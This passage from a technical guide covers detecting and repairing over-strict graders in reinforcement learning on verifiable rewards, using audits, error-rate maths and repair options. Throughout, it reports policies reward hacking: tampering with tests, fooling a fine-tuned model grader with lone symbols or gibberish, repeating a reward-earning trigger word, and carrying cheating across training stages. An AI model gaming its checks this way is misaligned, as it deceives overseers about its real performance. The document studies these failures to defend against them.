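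Counting extraction and comparison failures separately narrows the search further. A missing box is an extraction failure, while "0.5" marked wrong against "1/2" is a comparison failure. Verma recommends logging unreadable answers, format errors and responses cut off by the length limit, along with the full text and the grader version. If the reward is flat, Verma checks first whether responses finish, then whether the grader finds an answer in them, and then whether rewards vary within groups. Verma's first run on an arithmetic puzzle failed the first check because a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) cut off every response. With a limit of 1,024, only about 3% were cut off.

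A low count of extraction failures can be misleading if the grader falls back on the last number in the response. The fallback nearly always finds a number, but it may be from the middle of the working, and the log then records a wrong answer instead of a failed extraction. Verma describes an evaluation in which a model used up its 512 tokens before it reached the boxed answer, and the fallback picked up an intermediate number. Programming tasks have a similar distinction between a test file that fails to load and a test that runs and fails. The Pylint test that imported a function the description never named would count as a failure to load.

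Another useful list contains the problems that earned reward before the patch but have earned none since. It becomes informative only after each problem has been sampled in several groups. If each rollout has a 5% chance of success, a group of eight earns nothing 66% of the time even with a perfect grader. That chance falls to 29% over three groups and 4% over eight. The list will also include problems on which only exploits ever earned reward, where zero is the right result.

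The last signal, the gap between the training reward and an oracle's verdicts on the same rollouts, does bring in outside knowledge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) plots both curves during training, and calls a grader optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. If a share s of rollouts is correct, and FP and FN are the grader's two error rates, the gap is

FP × (1 − s) − FN × s

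The two kinds of error can cancel out. If half of the rollouts are correct and both error rates are 20%, the gap is zero, even though the grader misgrades one rollout in five. The gap also changes with the policy's skill. A grader with no false positives and a false-negative rate of 25% has a gap of −0.05 when 20% of rollouts are correct and −0.20 when 80% are.

### An audit routine

To measure the false-negative rate itself, a team has to label a sample of rollouts:

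1. Choose a recent stretch of training and count all accepted and rejected rollouts, before any filter removes some of them.
2. Divide the rejected rollouts by the stage at which they failed and by answer type or source. Draw a random sample from each category, and another from the accepted rollouts.
3. Have two models from different developers judge each sampled answer without seeing the grader's verdict.
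4. Have a person settle the disagreements and check a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed, including answers that both called wrong.
5. Scale each result up to the size of its category, then calculate the rate and an interval around it.

In this invented example, the grader accepted 4,000 of 10,000 rollouts.

| Category | Rollouts | Labelled | Correct in sample | Estimated correct |
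|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, no answer extracted | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| Rejected, number or fraction did not match | 4,000 | 100 | 5 | 200 |
| Rejected, interval or set did not match | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| Accepted | 4,000 | 100 | 95 | 3,800 |

The grader wrongly rejected an estimated 1,100 of 4,900 correct answers, so its false-negative rate is about 22%. Each category of N rollouts with n labels and a correct share p adds N² × p(1 − p)/n to the variance of the estimated count. The variances for the three rejected categories add up to 12,100, which gives a standard error of 110 answers. Including the uncertainty in the accepted category, the 95% interval for the false-negative rate is about 19% to 26%.

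This interval will be too narrow if many of the sampled rollouts come from the same problems. In that case, the team should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole problems.

More than half of the wrongly rejected answers are intervals or sets. If the grader accepted no interval or set answers during the period, it rejected every correct one, so its false-negative rate for them is 100%, even though only 60% of those rejections were mistakes.

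#### Why rejections alone are not enough

The rejected samples alone would have given only the share of rejections that were wrong, which was 1,100 out of 6,000, or 18%. Here that share happens to be close to the false-negative rate, but it can be far off. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) tested a checker that could reject an agent's finished work. In retail tasks, 16 of its 99 rejections were wrong (16%), and it rejected 17% of the 92 correct results. In airline tasks, 7 of its 32 rejections were wrong (22%), but it rejected 41% of the 17 correct results. With so few correct results, the true false-negative rate for airline tasks could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 64%.

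Estimating a grader's false-negative rate, the share of valid outputs it rejects, requires the acceptance rate during training as well as an audit of both accepted and rejected outputs. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, 99 of 101 accepted outputs were valid, as were 2 of 76 rejected ones. If those proportions hold during training, the false-negative rate would be about 3% if the grader accepts half of all outputs, but about 19% if it accepts a tenth.

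#### How far to trust the judges

Two models that agree may be making the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes. Judging errors matter most when false negatives are rare. If 2% of rejected answers are correct and the judges approve 2% of the incorrect ones, about half of the reported false negatives will be judging errors.

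The human check by Xu and colleagues covered only answers that both judges had approved, so it could not show how many correct answers the judges had rejected.

Zhang and colleagues checked their models' work for both wrong flags and missed ones. The models had flagged individual test requirements that neither the task description nor the existing code settled. Two people who did not know the models' verdicts both agreed with the flag in 33 of 45 cases. Among 30 unflagged requirements, one person found three that should have been flagged and the other found one. The two models also reviewed each other's evidence and debated 374 tasks, mostly ones where they had disagreed or been unsure. The debates cleared 171 of these tasks, so an audit that relied on the models' first verdicts would have reported many false negatives that did not exist.

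Recording why each correct answer failed also helps. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) lists four causes found by reading rollouts of command-line tasks: a wrong reference answer, a faulty program for computing the expected result, a check that demands a particular implementation, and tests that contradict each other. Many failures may share a cause. In *LegoEnv*, 997 repairs traced back to 33 root causes, and a single correction to a shared cause repaired every environment that had it.

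A full audit is too slow to run at every step. Gupta and Joshi describe a faster method that sends about 10% of a rule-based grader's rejections to a small model during training and keeps a running estimate of the false-negative rate. Occasional full audits can check whether that estimate is still accurate.

### Running the old grader alongside the new one

After patching a grader, a team can keep running the old version on every rollout and log its verdicts without using them as rewards. This compares the two graders on answers the policy writes after the patch, while regrading stored rollouts compares them only on earlier answers.

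Suppose the average reward falls from 0.60 to 0.35 after a stricter grader replaces the old one. If the old grader still accepts 60% of new rollouts, the stricter grading explains the fall. If the old grader also accepts only 35%, the policy's answers have changed.

The rollouts that only the old grader accepts are the best to read first, because they include both the exploits the patch blocks and the correct answers it newly rejects. Their number alone can't distinguish the two, because it falls if the policy abandons an exploit but also if the policy learns to write correct answers in a form the new grader accepts. If every rollout on a problem now gets zero, the reward discourages neither the exploits nor the rejected answers, so both can persist.

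Comparing the old and new graders misses correct answers that both reject and exploits that both accept. In agent tasks, the old grader needs its own copy of the agent's finished work so that running the grader cannot affect the real grade. If the patch removed files or tools that honest agents used, the old grader will also reject their failed attempts, and the drop in pass rate will look like a decline in the policy.

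### Telling the causes apart

A closed exploit, lost correct answers and a worse policy can all lower the reward, but they affect the other measurements differently.

| Measurement | Closed exploit | Lost correct answers | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grader's acceptance rate | Drops at the patch | Drops at the patch | Declines over time |
| Old grader's acceptance rate | Steady at first | Steady at first | Declines |
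| Correct share according to the oracle | Steady, may rise later | Steady at first | Declines |
| Reward minus oracle | Falls from positive toward zero | Becomes negative | Changes little |
| Answers that only the old grader accepts | Mostly exploits | Many correct | No marked increase |

Suppose that before the patch the average reward was 0.60 and the oracle judged 40% of rollouts correct. If the old grader had no false negatives, the remaining 0.20 came from exploits and other wrong answers. After the patch, the reward is 0.30 and the oracle still judges 40% correct. If the new grader accepts no wrong answers, the patch has removed the 0.20 that came from wrong answers and another 0.10 that came from correct ones. If the oracle's figure had also fallen to 30%, the grader could be accurate and the policy could have become worse.

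One cause can also lead to another, because a grader that rejects correct answers may eventually make the policy worse. The first few steps after a patch are therefore the most informative, since the policy has had little time to change.

A large fall in one task's success rate is not enough to show that its grader is too strict. In the Terminal-Bench repairs, one task's success rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. The original version had failed to build properly, which left its grader without a reference result, so that grader accepted outputs that the repaired one correctly rejected.

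### What training teams disclose

Teams can mistake environment faults for problems with the training method. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how engineers responded to crashes in an earlier model's training by tuning settings and trying new algorithms, then found that many of the failures came from the environment. In one case, system settings overrode the configuration, and some graders read the wrong values and returned wrong verdicts. The reported error rate after the fix is below 1%, but this is not a false-negative rate.

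*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes logging metrics for repetitive text and rare tokens alongside the reward. The training program also deliberately gives zero reward to any response with a highly repetitive passage, even if the grader accepts its final answer. A team that does the same should count these zeros separately so that they aren't mistaken for rejections by the grader.

The most detailed description of monitoring is in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for training coding agents. The system's display shows each task's success rate and separates tasks that have improved from those that have worsened. When the reward drops, engineers first look at why rollouts ended. Rollouts that failed because of the infrastructure get no weight in the update, so a crash does not count against the policy. The team compared its system with ten others. It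 credited one with full support for monitoring and diagnosis and two with partial support, and found no such support reported for the other seven.

Software libraries now provide some of the tools needed to detect over-strict grading. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a guide to its OpenEnv library, explains how to build a reward from separate parts that developers can inspect during training. In January 2026, Prime Intellect added automatic metric collection to its own library. Developers can use such tools to count extraction failures, but they still need an oracle to measure a false-negative rate.

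Other teams remove suspicious problems without auditing them. *Composition-RL* (2026) started with about 23,000 physics problems and dropped those for which a rule-based grader rejected all eight of a model's answers. It describes rule-based grading as reliable on the roughly 8,200 that remained. But a problem could remain with only one accepted answer, which is weak evidence that the grader is reliable on it. If a model always answers correctly and the grader rejects 80% of its answers at random, the problem still has an 83% chance of remaining.

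Among these disclosures, *Beam* comes closest to a real audit. It describes using model judges to find out why every rollout in some groups had failed. Because the judges examined only those groups, the check misses correct answers rejected in groups where other rollouts passed.

Developers of the most capable models have mainly described reward hacking, not over-strict grading. NIST notes their accounts of detecting and preventing it during training on coding tasks. Gupta and Joshi found that almost all published grader error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, not from a policy in training. They recommend that teams measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones on the policy's own outputs, and report both rates with uncertainty intervals at the start and end of training. They also recommend reporting an oracle's reward alongside the training reward.

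## Weighing false negatives against exploits and choosing a repair

Suppose an audit finds that a patch cut a grader's false-positive rate from 10% to 1% but raised its false-negative rate from 5% to 25%. J, which measures how much signal about correctness the grader passes on, fell from 0.85 to 0.74, so by this measure the patch made the grader worse. To avoid lowering J, the patch would have had to keep the false-negative rate at or below 14%.

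A team that looks at precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, will come to the opposite conclusion.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| False-negative rate | 5% | 25% |
| J | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Precision if 20% of answers are correct | 70% | 95% |
| Precision if 80% of answers are correct | 97% | 99.7% |

The effect of the lower J depends on the training method and the difficulty of the problems. Under Dr. GRPO, the signal shrinks by 13%, so the policy needs about 15% more steps. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong answers under ordinary GRPO is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With the patched grader, this gap is 6% larger than with the old one on problems the policy solves 20% of the time, 10% smaller on problems it solves half the time, and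 36% smaller on problems it solves 90% of the time.

The difference is greatest late in training, when the theory predicts a remaining error proportional to √(FN × (1 − FN)) / J, where FN is the false-negative rate. At any given step, that error is about 2.3 times as large with the patched grader. The patch therefore does little harm on hard problems but considerable harm on problems the policy has nearly mastered, if the errors are random and the two rates stay fixed.

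### When the exploit grows

The rates will not stay fixed if the policy can learn the exploit. Suppose the 10% of wrong answers the old grader accepted all came from one exploit that always earns reward. If the policy solves half the problems honestly, an honest attempt earns reward less than half the time, so training favours the exploit. Once the exploit makes up more than 21% of the wrong answers, the old grader's J is lower than the patched grader's 0.74. The old grader's J falls to 0.45 when the exploit's share reaches 50%, and to zero at 95%.

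The false-negative rate can also change. If the patch rejects a format that the policy can avoid, the rate may fall from 25% back to 5%, which raises J to 0.94. But if the patch rejects every correct answer on a quarter of the problems, J is about zero on those problems and the policy can't learn from them.

A low initial false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues depended on how much extra reward a trigger brought and how often the policy produced it at the start. A trigger that worked only half the time did not spread, because it brought too little extra reward. Before comparing J, a team needs to know whether the false positives come from scattered gaps in the tests or from something the policy can repeat.

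### Precision or J

Gupta and Joshi list an open disagreement in the advice to practitioners about whether to favour precision or maximise J. The evidence on each side is weaker than their description suggests.

The advice to favour precision comes from the first version of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained on short Python problems, with language models as judges predicting whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B's best validation score was 0.871, close to the 0.901 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, although the training reward was much higher. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted many more wrong ones. The paper concluded that a grader should raise precision even if that means rejecting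 more correct answers.

This comparison doesn't show whether precision or J is the better predictor. When two judges both accept nearly all correct answers, the one that accepts more wrong answers has lower precision and lower J, so both metrics predict the same winner.

A later revision drops the advice. It reports 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates but explains that the experiment could not have detected a difference between the two kinds of error. In each group, the program rejected either all the correct results or none of them, and separately accepted either all the wrong results or none. If it made only one kind of error, every reward in the group was the same and the policy learned nothing. If it made both, all the advantages changed sign. Swapping the two rates leaves the chances of these outcomes unchanged, apart from a small effect of format penalties.

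The other position is usually credited to Rad and colleagues, but their practical advice is to measure J early, because more computing cannot rescue a run if J is zero or negative. They also call false positives "especially dangerous". Their evidence is a comparison at the same J of 0.3, with errors that struck at random:

| Grader | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 20.8% |
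| Rejects 70% of correct programs | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| Accepts 70% of wrong programs | 0.3 | 14.6% |

The model started at about 13%, so it gained 3.2 points with false negatives and 1.8 with false positives. Rad and colleagues link this result to their prediction that learning is faster late in training when there are no false negatives. But that prediction favours the grader with only false positives, which produced the smaller gain.

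Their formula for the gap in advantage, J/σ, offers a better explanation. On a problem that the policy solves 13% of the time, the grader with only false negatives rewards few answers, so its rewards vary little. This makes σ small and the gap more than twice as large as with the other grader. The two gaps are equal when the policy solves a problem 50% of the time, and above that the false negatives do more harm. Most of the problems in this experiment were hard for the model, so the formula predicts the observed order.

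*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite result. In its experiments, which trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K school math problems, false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The formula would explain this if the models soon solved most of the problems, though that is a guess. Raising the number of rollouts per problem did not close the gap with error-free training. This does not refute Rad and colleagues' theory, which concerns the number of steps, but it does show that more sampling can't always make up for a poor grader.

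For random errors, then, a strict grader is better when the policy solves few of the problems, and a lenient one is better when it solves most of them. Exploits are not random, so a team has to decide about them on other grounds.

### What lenient graders do to training

Some lenient graders do little harm. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accept some programs that a larger set of tests rejects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that the faulty tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of false positives did not grow in any of the three model families, and in one it shrank. A run twice as long gave similar results.

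Close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. The rest apparently went to programs that the larger set of tests wrongly rejected. A team that switched to the larger set would therefore have rejected correct programs to fix a leak that hardly affected the policy.

Other lenient graders do serious damage. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and programming, found that performance declined when the training data included problems whose tests let wrong programs pass. It attributes the decline to the model learning to ignore unusual inputs or to write programs that were too slow. Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy fall below 1% when the grader accepted any answer containing a particular word.

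Gupta and Joshi attribute the contrast to whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The MBPP leaks differ from problem to problem, so a policy can't use one trick on all of them, but a word that always earns reward works on every problem. This suggests that before patching anything, a team can check whether the same trick earns reward on many problems and is becoming more common.

### Exploits, safety and starved training

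Another argument for strict graders is safety. A policy that earns reward by tampering with its tests may learn to deceive whoever checks its work, and may carry this behaviour over to tasks unrelated to the original flaw. If so, J undervalues a patch that blocks tampering, and a team should be willing to use the patch even if it rejects many correct answers.

The experiments above measured accuracy, so they do not test this argument. Gupta and Joshi describe a related study in which researchers first trained six models to imitate worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only stalled. A small amount of cheating can therefore pass from one stage of training to the next. But the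 models repeated the kind of cheating they had seen, so the result does not show that cheating spreads to other misbehaviour.

A grader that rejects too much correct work harms training too. *AceReason-Nemotron* also trained on problems whose faulty tests failed correct programs. The model stopped improving at a lower level, and the report suggests that it had discarded correct algorithms that it then lacked on new problems. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* conjectures, more hopefully, that false negatives make a policy try other solutions and do no harm where many solutions are correct. The effect probably depends on what the grader rejects. A policy can look for another solution if the grader accepts one, but a test that fails every correct use of an algorithm teaches the policy to avoid that algorithm.

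Stricter grading can also encourage reward hacking. In Wu and Tang's experiments, small models returned to tampering when they earned too little reward for honest solutions. A strict patch that rejects correct answers but leaves another exploit open could have the same effect. Safety is therefore a reason to close exploits, but not to reject doubtful answers in general.

The safety argument is strongest for tampering, where the trade-off is often avoidable. Thaman's restrictions, such as moving the grader out of the agent's reach, cut exploits sharply with no visible loss of honest work. For milder exploits, such as listing several candidate answers, the safety argument is weaker and the loss of correct answers matters more.

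### Narrowing the patch

The most direct repair is to make the patch less strict. When Zhong and colleagues relaxed two defences in their GPU graders, nearly all honest programs passed again and the stored attacks still failed.

A team can also apply a patch to fewer tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that harmful leaks were concentrated in tasks identifiable in advance. According to Gupta and Joshi, an audit of 16 sampled programs per task predicted where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst of 250 test suites removed about half of the false positives. The other 232 suites could stay unchanged, with no risk of new false negatives.

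Most of the work in a repair is finding a correct answer that the patch rejects, since the change itself is often small. Automated repair can also be cheap. Gupta and Joshi report that the procedure in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* cost $3.60. Loosening the defence creates a new risk that the old exploit will work again, or that it will appear in tasks the team didn't change.

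### Fixing the task

Sometimes the grader checks for something reasonable that the task description never mentioned. Adding the requirement to the description makes the test fair and leaves the defence in place. Zhang and colleagues fixed one task this way with a single sentence. Training on their audited tasks gained 2.5 points more than training on the originals, although the audited tasks differed from the originals in more than their descriptions.

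A person, or a model whose work people check, has to read each task and its tests to find the missing requirement. The repaired description can also reveal too much. If it lists everything the hidden tests look for, the policy can see how to satisfy them, and the task may become easier than the one the team wanted to train on. It helps to state the required behaviour, such as an error message for an empty setting, without describing the check.

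The reference answer may also be wrong, in which case no change to the description or the matching rules will help. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that artificially corrupted reference answers lowered performance by 8 to 10%, and that real errors in BIRD, a collection of database questions, lowered it by 6 to 12%. Training algorithms designed to tolerate noise did no better than plain GRPO. Wrong references are worse than ordinary false negatives because the grader rejects the right answer and also rewards a wrong one.

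The references also need careful checking. Gupta and Joshi report that the same study collected answers a grader had marked wrong, and 16.4% of them were correct. Some references were incomplete, and some comparisons missed equivalent answers.

### Sending rejections to a second grader

If the rejected answers take too many forms to list, a small language model can recheck them. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. The model receives the problem, the reference and the policy's answer, and outputs "True" or "False". The training program calls it only when the rule-based grader has rejected an answer.

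The average score on the team's four mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while each training step took about 6% longer. A version of the second grader that reasoned before replying was too slow to be practical.

Most of the gain came from the benchmark with hard-to-grade answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost a point on olympiad problems. The team also chose training problems where the rules were known to reject correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller with a typical training set.

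A second grader of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false-negative rate but may raise the false-positive rate. Suppose it rechecks the answers that the patched grader in the opening example rejected, and approves 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls from 25% to 5%, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 3%, and J rises from 0.74 to 0.92. The second grader would have to approve about 20% of the wrong answers for J to fall back to 0.74.

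That calculation again assumes random errors. Every exploit that the patch blocks now goes to the second grader, and if the second grader accepts it, the patch is useless. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report their model's false-positive rate. A team should test a second grader on stored exploits as well as on correct answers. The team can also send it only the answers that failed the comparison with the reference, and let rejections by the anti-exploit checks stand. In the boxed-answer example, "0.5" would go to the second grader, while a list of candidate numbers would stay rejected.

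### Rules first, then a larger judgement

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested the same arrangement with a general reasoning model as the second grader. This model also had 1.5 billion parameters, but it had no special training for grading and reasoned before grading each answer. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with rules alone. The 2.3-point gain required 25.7% more training time, about four times the overhead that Xu and colleagues report. The gap did not close with longer training. On general-science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

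The second grader recognised only half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected in the main training dataset, and 30% of the rejected answers it approved were wrong. Training still improved because the rules had already handled most of the answers.

The team then tried to improve the second grader by fine-tuning it for grading. On a fixed set of answers, it recognised more of the correct ones and made fewer mistakes. But from about step 450 of training, the policy learned to exploit it by submitting a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The training reward rose sharply while rewards from a trusted judge, GPT-4o, fell. That run's best score was 55.6%, barely above the score with rules alone. On another dataset, using the fine-tuned grader lowered performance from 58.7% to 55.5%.

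The untrained grader showed no sign of being exploited during the policy's training, but that may have been luck. In a separate test, it accepted 23.6% of answers that consisted only of empty symbols. The researchers suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this exploit, which a stronger policy might find.

A grader that gives its verdict directly, without writing out its reasoning, was more reliable during training. When the researchers used the 3-billion-parameter model from *xVerify*, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted judge's throughout the run. Such a grader produces less text that an exploit could influence. But a more accurate grader does not always produce a much better policy. Gupta and Joshi report that an *xVerify* model was far more accurate than Math-Verify on fixed answers but improved training by only 0.8 points.

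Using a trusted grader only occasionally is less effective against an exploit. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that doing this at one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required it at one step in two. Even then, the policy kept producing the trigger.

### Correcting the gradient

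A team that knows its grader's error rates can keep the grader unchanged and change how training uses the rewards. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) derive two such corrections in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction subtracts the false-positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. The average corrected reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as with a perfect grader. With the patched grader from the opening example, an accepted answer gets 1.34 and a rejected one gets −0.01. The correction requires both error rates, and dividing by a small J also magnifies chance differences.

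The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. One version gives accepted answers a weight of FN and rejected answers FN − 1. If FN is 25%, a correct answer gets +0.25 three times out of four and −0.75 otherwise, which averages to zero. A wrong answer that the grader nearly always rejects averages about −0.74. The update therefore pushes wrong answers down and, on average, leaves correct ones alone.

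Either correction must come after GRPO normalises the rewards, because normalising turns any two reward values into the same pair of advantages and would cancel an earlier correction.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when they added format-dependent false negatives. With real graders, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule-based rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimated reward models' error rates on labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics. In *Audit-First VAPO* (2026), a correction for noise raised accuracy from 70.5% to 72.4% and cost 8% more. The paper's own method reached 74.1%. It applied only the proposed updates it classified as unlikely to rest on a grading error, about 41% of the total, and could use a second grader.

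These corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a grader rejects every interval but no whole numbers, an average error rate is wrong for both. A correction also can't tell correct answers from wrong ones in a group where every answer scored zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes. No one had tested either correction against an exploit that the policy could learn.

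The correction therefore works best for errors that are nearly random and hard to remove, such as tests that sometimes time out. It also needs a current estimate of the error rate.

### Scoring the steps when every rollout fails

The patched grader would reward none of the rollouts in about a quarter of groups of eight on problems that the policy solves 20% of the time. A process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution, can still rank the rollouts in such a group.

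Using the process model's scores as the main reward is dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to exploit them, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. The exploitation did not occur when the researchers used the process model only for groups in which every rollout had failed. Under that restriction, a policy that can solve a problem legitimately gains nothing by exploiting the scores.

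The extra computing is limited to groups that would otherwise be wasted. But the process model now supplies the only reward signal on the hardest problems, and it may reward style over sound reasoning. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses. The process model's scores also don't correct the original grader's mistakes. If that grader rejects every correct answer to a problem, the process model may or may not rank those answers highest, and the problem will no longer stand out as one without a signal, so a team that uses this method should keep logging the original grader's zeros.

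### Retiring the task

Some tasks are not worth repairing. Removing them takes almost no compute and stops the grader from penalizing correct answers or rewarding wrong ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* supports removing tasks with wrong references, since it found no change to the algorithm that made up for them. If nobody could repair the 18 worst MBPP test suites, removing them would eliminate about half of the false positives and 7% of the tasks.

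Retiring tasks can remove the only ones of their kind. If a team retires every problem whose answer is an interval, the policy gets no practice with intervals. It is better to choose which tasks to retire by auditing them than by their pass rate, and to record each task's fault and restore the task once someone has fixed it.

### Choosing a repair

The choice depends mainly on whether the policy can learn the exploit and on whether the false negatives are random or concentrated.

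Stored rollouts help show whether the policy could learn the exploit. It probably could if it already produces the exploit without prompting, if the exploit earns reward more often than an honest attempt, and if it works on many problems. If the exploit's share of rollouts rises from one checkpoint to the next, the policy is already learning it. If the exploit involves tampering with the grader, the safety argument is a reason to treat it as learnable even when there is little evidence.

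To assess the false negatives, a team can compare the rejection rate of correct answers across problems and answer types. A rate near 25% everywhere suggests random errors, while rates of 0% for whole numbers and 100% for intervals show that the errors are concentrated in intervals. If the policy sometimes writes an accepted form of the answer to each affected problem, it can usually learn to use that form, and the errors do less harm than their rate suggests. The last column below covers problems where the grader accepts almost no correct answers.

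| | Random false negatives | Concentrated false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can learn the exploit** | Keep the patch, even if J is lower at first. Send rejections to a second grader that has passed a test on the stored exploits, or correct the gradient if the error rate is known. | Keep the exploit closed, but narrow the patch or fix the task before training on the affected problems. Retire those that nobody can repair. |
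| **The policy cannot learn the exploit** | Compare the graders by J, and by J/σ at the policy's current success rate. Remove the patch if the old grader is better. | Remove the patch from the affected problems and repair only the tests that leak most. |
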